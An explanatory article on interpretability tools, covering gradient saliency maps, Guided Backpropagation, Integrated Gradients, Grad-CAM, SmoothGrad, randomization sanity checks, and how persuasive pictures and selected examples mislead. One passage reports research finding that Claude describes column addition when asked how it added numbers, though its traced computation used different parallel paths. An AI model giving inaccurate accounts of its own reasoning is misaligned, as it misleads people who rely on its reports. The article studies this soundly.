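# How persuasive demonstrations shaped the choice of AI interpretability tools

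## What interpretability tools show, and when an explanation is true of the model

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks compute. An engineer can print out every number inside a network and still not know why it classified a particular photograph as a gazelle. Researchers have built many tools to explain such results, and the literature has grown quickly. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for "interpretable machine learning" and found 4 works for 2014 and 960 for 2024. Checking whether the tools' explanations are true has proved harder than producing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), places evaluation methods among the field's most pressing open problems.

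### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input is the brightness of each pixel and the output is a score for each category. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a score for every token that might come next. Simple units called neurons are arranged in layers between the input and the output. Each layer takes its numbers from the layers before it.

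A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which sets how strongly that input counts, then adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is called the neuron's activation. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a neuron with three inputs has a weighted sum of −2.0. Its function is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so the neuron passes an activation of 0.12 to the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations vary with the input.

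A program sets a network's weights automatically during training. It runs the network on an example, measures the error, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. After enough repetitions the network performs well, but the program does not record what any weight is for. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes the strategies a model learns this way as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

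A gradient is the rate at which one number changes as another number feeding into it changes. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, whereas many interpretability tools use the gradient of a category's score with respect to the input. If S is the score for "gazelle" and x is the brightness of one pixel, the gradient is ∂S/∂x. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the difference a tiny change in the pixel would make to the score.

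A gradient measures how sensitive a neuron's output is to tiny changes in an input around its current value, so an input can contribute a lot even when its gradient is close to zero. Suppose a sigmoid neuron's weighted sum is 10, all of it from one input. The activation is 0.99995, and a slight change to that input barely affects it, but removing the input would drop the activation to 0.5.

### Four families of tools

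Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For photographs, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the image, called a saliency map. LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, also score words or the columns of a table. Barez and colleagues note that these scores show which inputs influenced a prediction but not how the network used them.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes attention weights for each position in a text. These numbers determine how much that position draws on the others, and researchers can plot them as lines between words. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that the lines show where information may travel, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it.

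Feature visualization examines part of a network rather than a single prediction. The researcher picks a neuron and gradually adjusts the pixels of an image until the neuron responds strongly. Leavitt and Morcos warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that viewers may assume the resulting image represents everything the neuron does.

The most recent family of tools splits activations into features, which are properties that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the mention of a particular city. Researchers turned to it because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations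 as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the data used to train it. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts and their connections.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

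An explanation can convince its readers and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be plausible but false. Claude can correctly add 36 and 59 to get 95, and when a user asks how, it describes the school method of adding in columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and instead found two parallel paths, one that arrives at the rough size of the sum and another that arrives at its exact last digit. The school method is correct arithmetic, and a reader would have no reason to doubt that Claude had used it. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations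 people had written, but had to learn to add without them.

The account of the parallel paths also comes from an interpretability tool. The company says that the tool captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tool. The judgment that Claude's explanation is false is therefore only as reliable as the tracing.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simple enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic can generally find an input on which the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful. They worry more about explanations that are plausible but badly unfaithful. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a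 defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

### The missing answer key

Testing a classifier is fairly simple because somebody has already labelled the test photographs. Explanations have no such labels, and people cannot readily supply them. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Having volunteers outline the parts of a photograph that identify a gazelle does not help either, because the outlines record what a person would look at. If a network recognizes gazelles by the dry grass behind them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the grass, and a reviewer comparing the heatmap with the volunteers' outlines would judge it wrong.

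Smilkov and colleagues faced this problem in 2017. Gradient heatmaps are often speckled, and their method reduces the speckle by averaging the maps from many noisy copies of the same image. Since there was no ground truth, they followed earlier papers and judged the results by eye. One criterion was visual coherence, for instance whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. In a random sample of 200 images, they found their maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They also acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network was doing. Judging maps by coherence cannot rule this out, and for the network that looks at grass, it would favour the wrong map.

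In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that evaluation in the field relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They considered this reasonable as a first check but inadequate for comparing methods. Nine years later, Barez and colleagues find that researchers still often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility.

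One way to build an answer key for grading explanations is to delete part of an input and measure the change in the model's score. This is difficult with natural photographs because something has to fill the hole, and the network may react to the filler. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data from which parts can be removed cleanly. A part's importance is the model's score on the whole input minus its score without that part. The resulting key records what the model uses, including any misleading shortcut it has learned, rather than what should determine the right answer. Nine widely used explanation methods showed significant limitations when graded against this key.

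*Pando* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look inside models, instead uses models that follow a decision tree the experimenters know in advance. It tests whether a tool helps to predict a model's behaviour on new cases better than questioning the model from outside does. Both approaches use artificial cases so that the correct explanation is known. A method that succeeds on them may still fail on a network trained on ordinary photographs or web text, for which no one knows the correct explanation.

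Without an answer key to check explanations against, researchers have relied on indirect measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 such measures. They also cite several studies that examined measures of this kind and found many unreliable.

### Demonstrations and evaluations

A demonstration is a picture, an example or a live system that its makers show to convince an audience that a method works. An evaluation is a test that the method could fail. The same heatmap can be used for either. Leavitt and Morcos use the example of a saliency map that highlights the ears in a photograph of a cat. Printed in a paper, the map is a demonstration. Readers agree that ears are a sensible way to recognize a cat, and they credit the method with finding this out. To turn the map into an evaluation, a researcher could replace the network's learned weights with random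 numbers and draw the map again. The network can then no longer recognize cats, so if the map still highlights the ears, it reflects the photograph more than the network.

Demonstrations can be useful. Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as the proper starting point for a hypothesis, but they complain that researchers too often stop there, even though a vivid graphic can give "a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it is accurate.

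Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three kinds of evaluation: experiments in which specialists use explanations in their actual work, cheaper experiments in which lay people perform a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output, and computational measures that involve no people. Good results with people show that explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users follow the model more readily when the highlights look sensible, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

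A demonstration can also serve as an evaluation. Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes ahead, but they found the concept "rabbit" active before Claude had begun the line that would end in that word. When they suppressed the concept, the line ended in "habit". The example makes an attractive demonstration, but it was also a test, since the result contradicted what the researchers expected. One couplet cannot establish how often Claude plans ahead. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims must be reproducible, open to refutation and able to predict new behaviour if they are to serve as evidence about models.

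### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

- 2013: Simonyan and colleagues draw heatmaps from the gradients of an image classifier.
- 2014: Zeiler and Fergus publish pictures of what each layer of an image classifier responds to.
- 2015: Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google release the network-generated images known as DeepDream.
- 2016: Ribeiro and colleagues introduce LIME.
- February 2017: Doshi-Velez and Kim call for rigorous evaluation of interpretability.
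- 2017: Lundberg and Lee introduce SHAP.
- 2017: Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer, and with it a new supply of attention weights to plot.
- 2017: Olah and colleagues publish their work on feature visualization in *Distill*, an online journal.
- 2018: Adebayo and colleagues find that many saliency methods produce nearly the same map after the network's weights have become random.
- 2019: Jain and Wallace dispute the use of attention weights as explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter reply.
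- 2020: Olah, Cammarata and colleagues publish *Zoom In*, which explains parts of an image classifier as circuits of connected features and introduces the idea of superposition.
- 2022: Elhage and colleagues study superposition in small toy networks.
- 2023: Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic use a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small language model.
- 2024: Templeton and colleagues extract millions of features from a far larger model.
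- 2024: Anthropic releases Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot with one feature turned up, which Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post of the following year, calls "delightful".
- 27 March 2025: Anthropic publishes its tracing of Claude's arithmetic and rhymes.
- 1 December 2025: Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announces a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.
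- October 2026: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread its best-known examples of polysemantic neurons.
- 23 November 2026: Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single neurons can steer a model about as well as trained tools.
- 3 December 2026: Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift at Anthropic from fully decomposing models to present-day safety work.

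Gradient heatmaps had circulated for five years before Adebayo and colleagues published their randomization test. This order of events suggests that persuasive pictures helped the method spread, but it does not prove it, since researchers may adopt a tool because it is free, quick or the only one available. This history leaves open whether demonstrations drove the uptake of interpretability tools, and whether users changed their practice when critics showed that some of the explanations were unreliable.

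## How pictures and chosen examples persuade

Anyone who accepts a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears as an explanation assumes that the method reflects something real about the network, and that the example is typical, so maps for other cats would look similar. Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers too often leave both assumptions unchecked, and that attractive pictures make the problem worse. In their view, untested methods spread faster because even an inaccurate graphic can make people feel that they understand.

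Gradient heatmaps are especially prone to looking sensible even when they reveal little about the network, because they tend to highlight edges, which also attract the human eye. Leavitt and Morcos also compare looking through visualizations to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots, because researchers may see in the pictures what they already believed.

Experiments can test both claims in the diagnosis, that pictures make people feel they understand more and that their actual understanding increases less. Leavitt and Morcos cite two user studies on actual understanding. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017) found that heatmaps from a system that answers questions about images did not help people predict its answers. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output on new images. Psychology has a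 longer line of experiments on the feeling of understanding, many of them using pictures of the brain.

### Brain images and the feeling of understanding

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, asked 156 students to read three short articles about invented brain-scan studies, each with faulty reasoning. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. They rated the reasoning highest in articles with a brain image, although the image added no information.

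The effect might have come from the images' visual complexity, so McCabe and Castel had 128 more students compare brain images with equally colourful maps of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The brain images again scored higher, although the difference passes the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test. Another 108 students read a real BBC article entitled "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those whose copy included a brain image agreed more with its conclusion that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector.

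The finding attracted nearly 40 citations a year, some of which exaggerated it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on it but had trouble reproducing it, and found no successful replication in the published literature. They then ran ten experiments with the BBC article and 1,971 people. Pooling these with the original data, they estimated that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. McCabe and Castel's data alone had given an estimate of 0.26 points.

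Michael and colleagues had more success replicating a related finding by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), that irrelevant neuroscience wording makes bad explanations more satisfying. When five new experiments were pooled with the original, the estimated effect was 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Michael and colleagues suggest that the picture may have added little to the BBC article because the text was already full of neuroscience language.

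Because of this failure to replicate, the brain-image effect cannot be used as proof that scientific-looking pictures make any claim more believable. The failure weakens Leavitt and Morcos's argument less, because they were writing about the feeling of comprehension rather than agreement with a conclusion. Ikeda, Kitagami and colleagues (2013) measured that feeling directly in *Neuroscientific information bias in metacomprehension*. People who read a neuroscience text with brain images rated their own comprehension higher than people who read the text alone, but did no better on a comprehension test. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) likewise report in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* that neuroscience information has small or moderate effects on laypeople's sense of understanding but does not change what they actually understand. Across 60 experiments, the effects were stronger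 for text than for brain images, and stronger on readers' satisfaction than on how convincing they found the material.

The comparison between brain images and interpretability heatmaps is loose. McCabe and Castel's pictures repeated information already in the text, whereas a heatmap may be a reader's only evidence of what a network is doing. A commentary carried by the American radio station KNKX (2013) proposed that brain images may persuade mainly when people lack more reliable ways to judge the research. Readers of interpretability papers are often in that position, because there is rarely a known correct explanation to check against.

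Prior beliefs also affect what people find persuasive. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), people who read about a neuroscience study judged it sound when its result suited their beliefs and poor when the same study's result did not. The cat heatmap is more convincing for the same reason, because viewers already expect ears to matter.

### How data scientists used explanation charts

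More direct evidence comes from people who use interpretability tools at work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used charts from SHAP, the attribution method. The other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, and users can plot and inspect each one.

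The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had replaced the real ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the eleven participants noticed something wrong there. On average, the eleven caught 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38, could not account for it, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

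Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the tools' real charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. Respondents who saw the manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but the two groups' ratings of whether it was ready to deploy did not differ significantly. Across the whole survey, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment, 14.2% were neutral, and the rest, about two-thirds, were in favour.

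Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe what the score axis measured in charts explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the other two kinds of chart. Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trusted the tools. But the survey had no group without charts, so it cannot show that seeing a chart made anyone more willing to deploy the model. Many respondents said they had relied on intuition from past projects, and some cited the model's performance figures. One of the eleven observed participants relied on reputation, reasoning that SHAP was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". In *Rhetorical XAI*, Liu, Su and Lease (2025) explicitly treat explanations as persuasion that works through credibility and emotion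 as well as logic.

### Placebo explanations

Drug trials give some patients a dummy pill because people may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, applied the same idea to explanations. They recruited 796 people online and showed each person ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. Bar charts showed how much each input supposedly mattered to each model, and participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate in the real world. In each pair, one model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was the right answer because all the test listings were from New York.

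One group saw bar charts of random importance scores as a placebo. Another saw SHAP scores, and two more saw the weights of ridge and lasso regression, simple models that many researchers consider interpretable in themselves. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct, simpler data | Correct, data with eight more inputs | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
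| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

The lasso result of 54.2% might have looked like a small benefit if there had been no placebo group, whose random scores did just as well. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who got no help from the charts picked the model with the lower displayed error. On the data with more inputs, that strategy would have been right for six of the ten pairs, close to the placebo group's 60.2%. SHAP beat the placebo on those data by about nine percentage points, so its charts may have contained some useful information, but its lead on the simpler data was only three points.

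The experiment measured the quality of people's decisions, not their trust in the charts. It therefore supports Leavitt and Morcos's point about actual understanding, but does not show how convincing people found the random charts.

### How people read heatmaps

People also judge heatmaps by features that have little to do with the network. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people maps from Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method that produces coarse, blurry heatmaps. For each of 60 images, participants saw nine versions of the map with different display settings and selected those they thought faithfully captured the object in the photograph.

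Participants accepted more versions when the map spilled over the edges of the object than when it missed part of it, with averages of 3.59 and 2.41 out of nine. The drawing style also mattered. When the map was too large, participants accepted an average of 4.24 versions drawn as contour lines, 3.90 drawn as heatmaps and 2.63 drawn as two-tone masks.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous maps and asked only whether each map fitted the object, so their results concern plausibility rather than faithfulness. The results still imply that a method can gain approval by highlighting a large area. If a map for the network that recognizes gazelles by the dry grass highlighted both the grass and the gazelle, viewers could easily accept it and would probably think the network had found the animal.

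### The arithmetic of selection

Researchers also choose which pictures readers see. Suppose, for illustration, that a network's neurons respond to nothing meaningful, but 1% of them happen to respond most strongly to images that look alike to a person. A researcher who inspects 1,000 of these neurons should expect to find 10 that look coherent, enough to fill a page of a paper. The chance of finding none is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the paper showed only the coherent neurons, every picture would be genuine, but readers would get a false impression of the network.

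Selecting the best example weakens the evidence it provides. If half the neurons in a second network are coherent because they detect something real, a randomly chosen neuron is 50 times more likely to look coherent there than in the meaningless network, where only 1% do. A coherent picture of a randomly chosen neuron is therefore good evidence that the network is meaningful. But a researcher who searches 1,000 neurons and publishes the best one is almost certain to find a coherent picture in either network, so the published picture provides almost no evidence about which network it came from. Reporting the number of coherent neurons would help far more, since the meaningful network should have about 500 and the meaningless one about 10.

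Trying several settings raises the number of meaningless neurons that appear meaningful by chance. If the researcher can draw each neuron's picture in five ways, and each picture has an independent 1% chance of looking coherent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. The expected number of showcase examples among 1,000 meaningless neurons rises from 10 to 49. Leavitt and Morcos point out that cherry-picking can be unintentional, and they warn that judging pictures by eye adds to "researcher degrees of freedom", the many small choices that can tilt a result.

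### What an example can establish

A single example can prove that something exists or refute a claim that it never happens. The "rabbit" couplet, for instance, was enough to show that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme ahead, if the tracing was accurate.

Leavitt and Morcos consider proof of existence a weak result, because it rarely shows whether the network depends on the thing found. They cite a neuron that Radford and colleagues (2017) found in a text-prediction network. The neuron responded to whether a passage was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) later switched it off, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, so it was a mistake to treat the neuron as the network's sentiment detector.

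Examples can also suggest hypotheses that nobody would have thought to test. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons they had not anticipated, which respond where fine detail meets a smooth or blurred area. Their paper, *Zoom In*, compares inspecting single neurons to early microscopy. According to the paper, scientists made little use of microscopes for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells changed biology, although it was a qualitative result that involved no statistics.

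The history of cell theory also shows what pictures can and cannot establish. Olah and colleagues recall that Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, that cells are the basic units of living things and that each is both a distinct entity and a building block. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Seeing cells established that they existed, but not how they formed. Olah and colleagues do not rely on pictures alone, and offer seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves.

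Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, respond most directly to the problem of selection. They argue that some patterns are so complex and orderly that luck cannot plausibly explain them, even if the researcher hunted for them. Hooke's cells would have been a discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first. The calculation above assumed that one meaningless neuron in 100 would produce a convincing picture by luck. If one in a billion did, a search through 1,000 meaningless neurons would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a picture. But researchers usually estimate these odds by eye, and may be impressed too easily.

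Olah and Jermyn add that numbers can also mislead. In their group's work on sparse autoencoders, a change to the training method looked promising on summary statistics, but when the researchers inspected the features, they realized that the statistics were misleading.

Their argument also requires that the pattern could only have come from the network. They think Google's DeepDream images meet this condition because nothing else could have supplied such elaborate structure. They concede that some saliency maps do not, because much of the structure in those maps comes from the original photograph. It therefore takes a separate argument or experiment to find out whether those maps reveal anything about the network.

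## Heatmaps over images: cleaner pictures and the randomization tests

Between 2013 and 2017, researchers published several gradient-based methods for drawing saliency maps. Their papers usually set the new maps beside older ones and pointed out that the new ones were cleaner, sharper or a better fit to the object. In 2018 another group drew maps for networks with random weights, and some of the sharpest methods produced nearly the same pictures as they had for trained networks.

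### The plain gradient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the network's score for a category. The method starts from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a fixed offset, S(x) = w·x + b. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Close to any particular image, a linear function approximates a deep network's score, and the weights of that function are the gradient, ∂S/∂x. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for every pixel. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest in absolute value.

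The paper printed maps for randomly selected test images, which protects against hand-picking. Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to draw boxes around objects and entered the boxes in a 2013 contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own entry the year before, which had learned from marked object positions. But the contest measured whether the maps helped to locate objects, which a map can do without showing how the network recognized them.

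The maps were speckled, and they matched the objects only roughly. Most of the later methods set out to fix this.

### Guided Backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a simplified image classifier and wanted to see what its neurons responded to. They tried the deconvnet, a technique from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It sends a neuron's activation backward through the network to form an image, but it did not produce sharp, recognizable pictures for the higher layers of their classifier.

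Their solution changes what happens at a ReLU, the function that most image classifiers apply to each neuron's sum. A ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. When a computer calculates an ordinary gradient, it works backward from the output and blocks the signal at any ReLU whose input was negative. The deconvnet instead blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Guided Backpropagation blocks it in both cases. With made-up numbers for three neurons, the rules work as follows:

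| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number entering the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving from the layer above | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Signal sent on by the plain gradient | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Signal sent on by the deconvnet | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Signal sent on by Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The rule discards evidence against the neuron's response, such as the −4 at neuron A. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is no longer a true gradient. They argued for the method with side-by-side pictures, in which Guided Backpropagation gave "cleaner visualizations" than the deconvnet. They measured their classifier's accuracy on several datasets, but judged the pictures by eye.

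### Multiplying by the image

Another way to sharpen a map is to multiply each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value, written x ⊙ ∂S/∂x. This makes sense in a linear model, where the product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. But Smilkov and colleagues warned in 2017 that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. And if the computer stores black as 0, the product is 0 for every black pixel, so a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

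Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the image, but its inventors, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, argued for it mainly from theory. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) addresses inputs that matter even though the gradient is zero. One of its examples is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although raising x from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output.

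Their method compares the input x with a baseline x̄, usually a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points.

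Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing attributions by altering the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring the drop in the network's score. They rejected this test because the score may drop simply because the altered photographs look unnatural. They could not think of an empirical test that separated such effects from errors by the network or by the attribution method.

They therefore proposed axioms, rules that any attribution method should obey. Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both violate it. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that always give the same outputs. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for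 the baseline. Integrated Gradients satisfies all three. They also offered a proof that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only the straight line always gives interchangeable features equal scores.

The theory was less conclusive than it first appeared. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves four new versions using different sets of axioms. Axioms also leave some choices open. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while a rival rule from economics splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

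Appearance also mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a random-noise baseline would represent the absence of an object as well as a black image does, but that black may show edges more cleanly. They also printed their maps beside gradient-times-input maps and judged that their own better reflected the distinctive features of each photograph.

The paper's best practical evidence comes from chemistry. In a network that predicts how molecules behave, Integrated Gradients gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours. The researchers investigated and found a design flaw, which they could confirm independently of the scores. The network was not fully combining its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms.

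### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad

A sharp map may still fail to show which category it explains. When Smilkov and colleagues drew maps for two different objects in the same photograph, Guided Backpropagation seemed the worst at telling them apart. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM to separate categories. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, whose activations form a stack of coarse grids. Each grid A^k shows where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the category's score over each grid to get a weight for that grid:

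α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂A^k_ij

Here Z is the number of cells in the grid. The method then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero, which gives the map ReLU(Σ α_k A^k). The map looks like a soft blob when stretched over the photograph. A variant called Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the variant, Guided Grad-CAM, by asking people which category a map explained. For photographs containing two kinds of object, participants identified the category 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation. The maps therefore carried information about the category, but the experiment could not show whether they highlighted what the network had used.

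SmoothGrad, the averaging method of Smilkov and colleagues, tackles the speckle directly. If M is the map for a single image and ε_i is the random noise added to copy i of n, the averaged map is:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε_i)

Smilkov and colleagues had some evidence for the idea beyond the pictures. When they altered an image by an amount too small to see, the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply, which suggested that much of the speckle was meaningless. But they had no ground truth, so they chose the settings and judged the finished maps by eye. Noise equal to 10–20% of the image's brightness range looked best, and averaging more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

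"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" is open about how much a map's appearance depends on display choices. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the researcher caps them, the map may be almost entirely black. On ImageNet photographs, ignoring whether a gradient was positive or negative also gave clearer pictures.

Researchers continued to work on smoother maps. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining speckle to SmoothGrad, because the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range. Appearance also remained a selling point. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends SmoothGrad's maps as "more aligned with human expectations and more interpretable", although a network need not work the way people expect.

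### The randomization tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a saliency map cannot help debug a network if the map stays the same when the network changes. They devised two tests of whether maps change with the network.

The model test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again. Adebayo and colleagues ran one version that randomized layer after layer, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained, and another that randomized a single layer and left the rest intact.

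The data test trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled. The networks in the experiment memorized these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. A method that explains how a network connects images with their labels should give a different map for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels.

For photographs, the researchers used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also used two smaller kinds of network, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They ran the data test only on the smaller networks.

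They compared the maps by eye and with several numerical measures. The most important was rank correlation, which compares how the two maps rank their pixels by score. It is 1 when the rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. They calculated it both with signed scores and with absolute values. They also used SSIM, a measure of how similar two images are in structure, and compared the edges in the two maps.

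| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fail |
| Gradient times input | Object stays visible, but signed rank correlation drops to about 0 | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Object stays visible, but signed rank correlation drops to about 0 | Mixed |

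SmoothGrad maps based on the plain gradient changed substantially in the data test. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The clearest failure involved a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights.

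Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed about as high as Guided Backpropagation's, so the choice of measure affected which methods seemed to respond to the network.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector involves no network or training, but its pictures closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. A viewer could easily mistake the outline of a bird for evidence that the network had recognized the bird's shape.

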